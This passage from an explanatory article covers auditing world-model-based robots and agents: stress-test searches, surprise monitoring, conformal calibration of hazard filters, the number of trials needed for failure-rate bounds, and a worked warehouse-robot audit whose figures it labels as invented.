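5. After the search, rerun the worst layouts with new random seeds and test their neighbours.

The last step matters because a search for extreme values also finds lucky accidents.

BasinLens found a layout above a high error threshold in 55% of searches, compared with 11% for random testing. A search with the Gaussian process alone did so in 41%, a difference from BasinLens that could be due to chance. On new seeds, the worst layouts still had larger errors than the default one (1.31 against 1.19). In another set of layouts, the average error was 1.25 around the worst ones and 0.55 around random ones, so the failures covered regions rather than isolated points.

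Some failures were easy to see. In Two-Room, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, because the predicted agent stopped while the real one kept moving. In 92 of 900 layouts scanned separately with DINO-WM, the agent went through an opening in a wall but the model predicted that it would stay on the original side. A benchmark that averages over ordinary starting positions would show little sign of either problem.

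However, Shi and colleagues chose the layouts to be valid rather than typical, so 92 out of 900 isn't an estimate of how often the failure happens in use. Large prediction errors also didn't identify the layouts where planning suffered most. Ranking plans with the true simulator instead of LeWorldModel improved progress towards the goal by 0.44 on high-error layouts, 0.47 on medium-error layouts and 0.33 on random ones. An auditor should therefore run the planner in the situations that such a search finds, rather than assume that the worst predictions cause the worst decisions.

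### Surprise usually comes too late

An agent can also monitor itself in use by measuring surprise, the difference between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of what the camera then records. Maes and colleagues tested this with LeWorldModel in three environments. Surprise rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, and the increase was statistically significant in all three. It rose less when an object changed colour, and that increase was not significant.

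If the encoder has dropped a feature, that feature is missing from both the prediction and the new encoding, so a change in it causes no surprise. Missing a change in colour is harmless for a block but not for a warning light. A larger pretrained encoder doesn't necessarily solve this. In the environment with the robot arm and cube, DINO-WM's surprise didn't rise significantly for either change.

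Surprise also can't be measured until the next frame arrives to be compared with the prediction. With half-second steps like those in AD-E2E-JEPA, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 15 metres in that time. The warning may still come soon enough if a tyre starts to lose pressure, but not if a pedestrian steps into the road.

A model's uncertainty about its next prediction can give an earlier warning. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on successful recordings of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables. The model's uncertainty identified 95% of failed recordings, compared with 88% for its prediction error. In one case, uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable, then returned to normal once the cable lay out of view on the floor. The test included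 only nine failures, so the percentages are imprecise.

How the agent responds to surprise also matters. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject unreliable sensor readings, which made driving agents more robust to corrupted images. But a hazard the model has never encountered could look like a sensor fault, and an agent that rejected the reading would miss the hazard. Slowing down while checking the reading against another sensor would be safer.

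### How many hazards and trials an audit needs

Mootz and colleagues set their filters' thresholds with conformal calibration, which limits the chance of missing a hazard regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The auditor collects n hazards that weren't used in training and records the filter's danger score for each. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the kth lowest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold.

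This works because a new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below the kth lowest is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. Since k has to be at least 1, the method requires

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

Setting a threshold for a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 held-out hazards. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The hazards must be independent, so Mootz and colleagues used one per episode.

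The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might have collected. With exactly 99 hazards, there is still a 13.5% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above 2%. The auditor needs 299 hazards to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% (an original calculation).

The guarantee also covers only hazards like those in the calibration set. In the maze, the calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas a planner searches for plans that best meet its objective and may favour dangerous ones that the filter scores as safe. Ward and colleagues set their threshold using only successful recordings, so it limits false alarms but not missed hazards. With seven calibration recordings, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in eight.

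A similar limit applies to trials of the whole agent. By the same calculation as for missing training examples, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%, so the auditor can't rule out a rate of one in 200. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In either case, the trials have to be representative of normal use. Passing 300 stress-test scenarios, or passing old tests again after fixing the failures they revealed, doesn't support the same bound.

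### Hazards nobody has listed

Probes, replays and calibration sets need examples of the hazard, so they can't cover one that nobody has thought of. Several measures reduce this gap but don't eliminate it.

Sensors that bypass the encoder are probably the most useful. A laser scanner can stop a robot when anything solid is too close, whether or not the world model represents it. A second camera connected to the same encoder would add little, because components with shared representations and training data can fail together, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety. They also note that a model used as a test is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

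A separate safety encoder helps if its labels describe harm rather than particular objects. The safety encoder in the maze could have learned to recognize any visible obstacle that the ball sometimes hit, but it would still miss hazards that have never caused a recorded contact.

Incident reports from other operators can add hazards to the list, and an agent can help to collect them. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) presents a detector for inspection robots that sorts readings into successes, known failures and anomalies that fit neither group. The log also gives a rough idea of how incomplete the list is. According to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about

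(number of types that have occurred exactly once) / (total number of incidents).

Physics simulators can also produce failures that are missing from the recordings, but their equations need the right values. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that friction and material properties are hard to determine from images alone. An auditor should therefore test a plausible range of these values instead of trusting one estimate.

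### A worked audit of a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to use a robot to carry pallets through a warehouse. The robot has a front camera and a JEPA world model, and its planner minimises the latent distance to an image of the loading bay. The auditor starts with three hazards, each of which the model might lose for a different reason. A fallen pallet is rare, a person stepping out of an aisle is unpredictable, and a thin film of oil is invisible to the camera. All the results here are invented.

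The auditor stages 200 scenes with each hazard (a dummy stands in for the person) and 200 matching scenes without it:

| Balanced accuracy | Fallen pallet | Person at the end of an aisle | Oil on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on raw images | 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Probe on the latent state | 96% | 54% | 50% |

The encoder represents the pallet, so the auditor next tests the predictor by replaying 60 staged collisions with a foam pallet. A contact classifier recognises 95% of the collisions from the encoded real frames but only 30% from rollouts that start half a second earlier. The error is therefore in the predictor, probably because the human drivers in the training data always stopped. After the company adds simulated collisions to the training data, the classifier recognises 92% of the collisions from the rollouts.

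The planner still hits the pallet in 12 of 100 simulated runs, and in most of these its chosen rollout contained the collision. The predicted collision did not affect the choice because the planner's cost function measures only the distance to the goal. The company adds a penalty for predicted contact, and collisions fall to two.

The person is clearly visible in the images but missing from the latent state, so training the predictor on collisions wouldn't help. The company trains a separate safety encoder and calibrates its threshold on 299 new staged encounters. The robot slows down whenever this encoder detects someone near the end of an aisle, so it doesn't have to predict whether the person will step out.

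No encoder can recover the oil from these images. The remedy is either another sensor or a speed at which the oil doesn't matter. A robot that brakes at a metres per second squared from a speed of v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop:

| Speed | Dry floor, a = 1 | Oily floor, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 5.6 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |

The company limits the robot to 0.6 metres per second in areas where forklifts sometimes leak oil.

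The auditor then runs adaptive stress testing in a physics simulator, with an adversary that controls the load, the floor's grip and people's movements. In the most likely failure it finds, the robot is carrying a heavy load down a slightly damp ramp and can't stop in time for someone at the bottom. This failure isn't on the list. The company extends the speed limit to ramps, and the auditor adds the scenario to the tests.

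Finally, the robot completes 300 ordinary runs without hitting anything, which puts the upper limit on its collision rate at about 1% per run. If the company's fleet will make 10,000 runs a day, that result is compatible with up to 100 collisions a day. Showing that the fleet will have fewer than one collision a year would take about 11 million runs without a collision, or three years of the whole fleet's work.

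The auditor therefore approves only a few robots at low speed, each with a laser scanner connected directly to the brakes. After several months, the log contains 40 incidents, mostly emergency stops, and six types of incident have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 6/40, or 15%, so the auditor recommends keeping the speed limits. The auditor then stages each of the six and runs the same tests in the same order, beginning with the probe.
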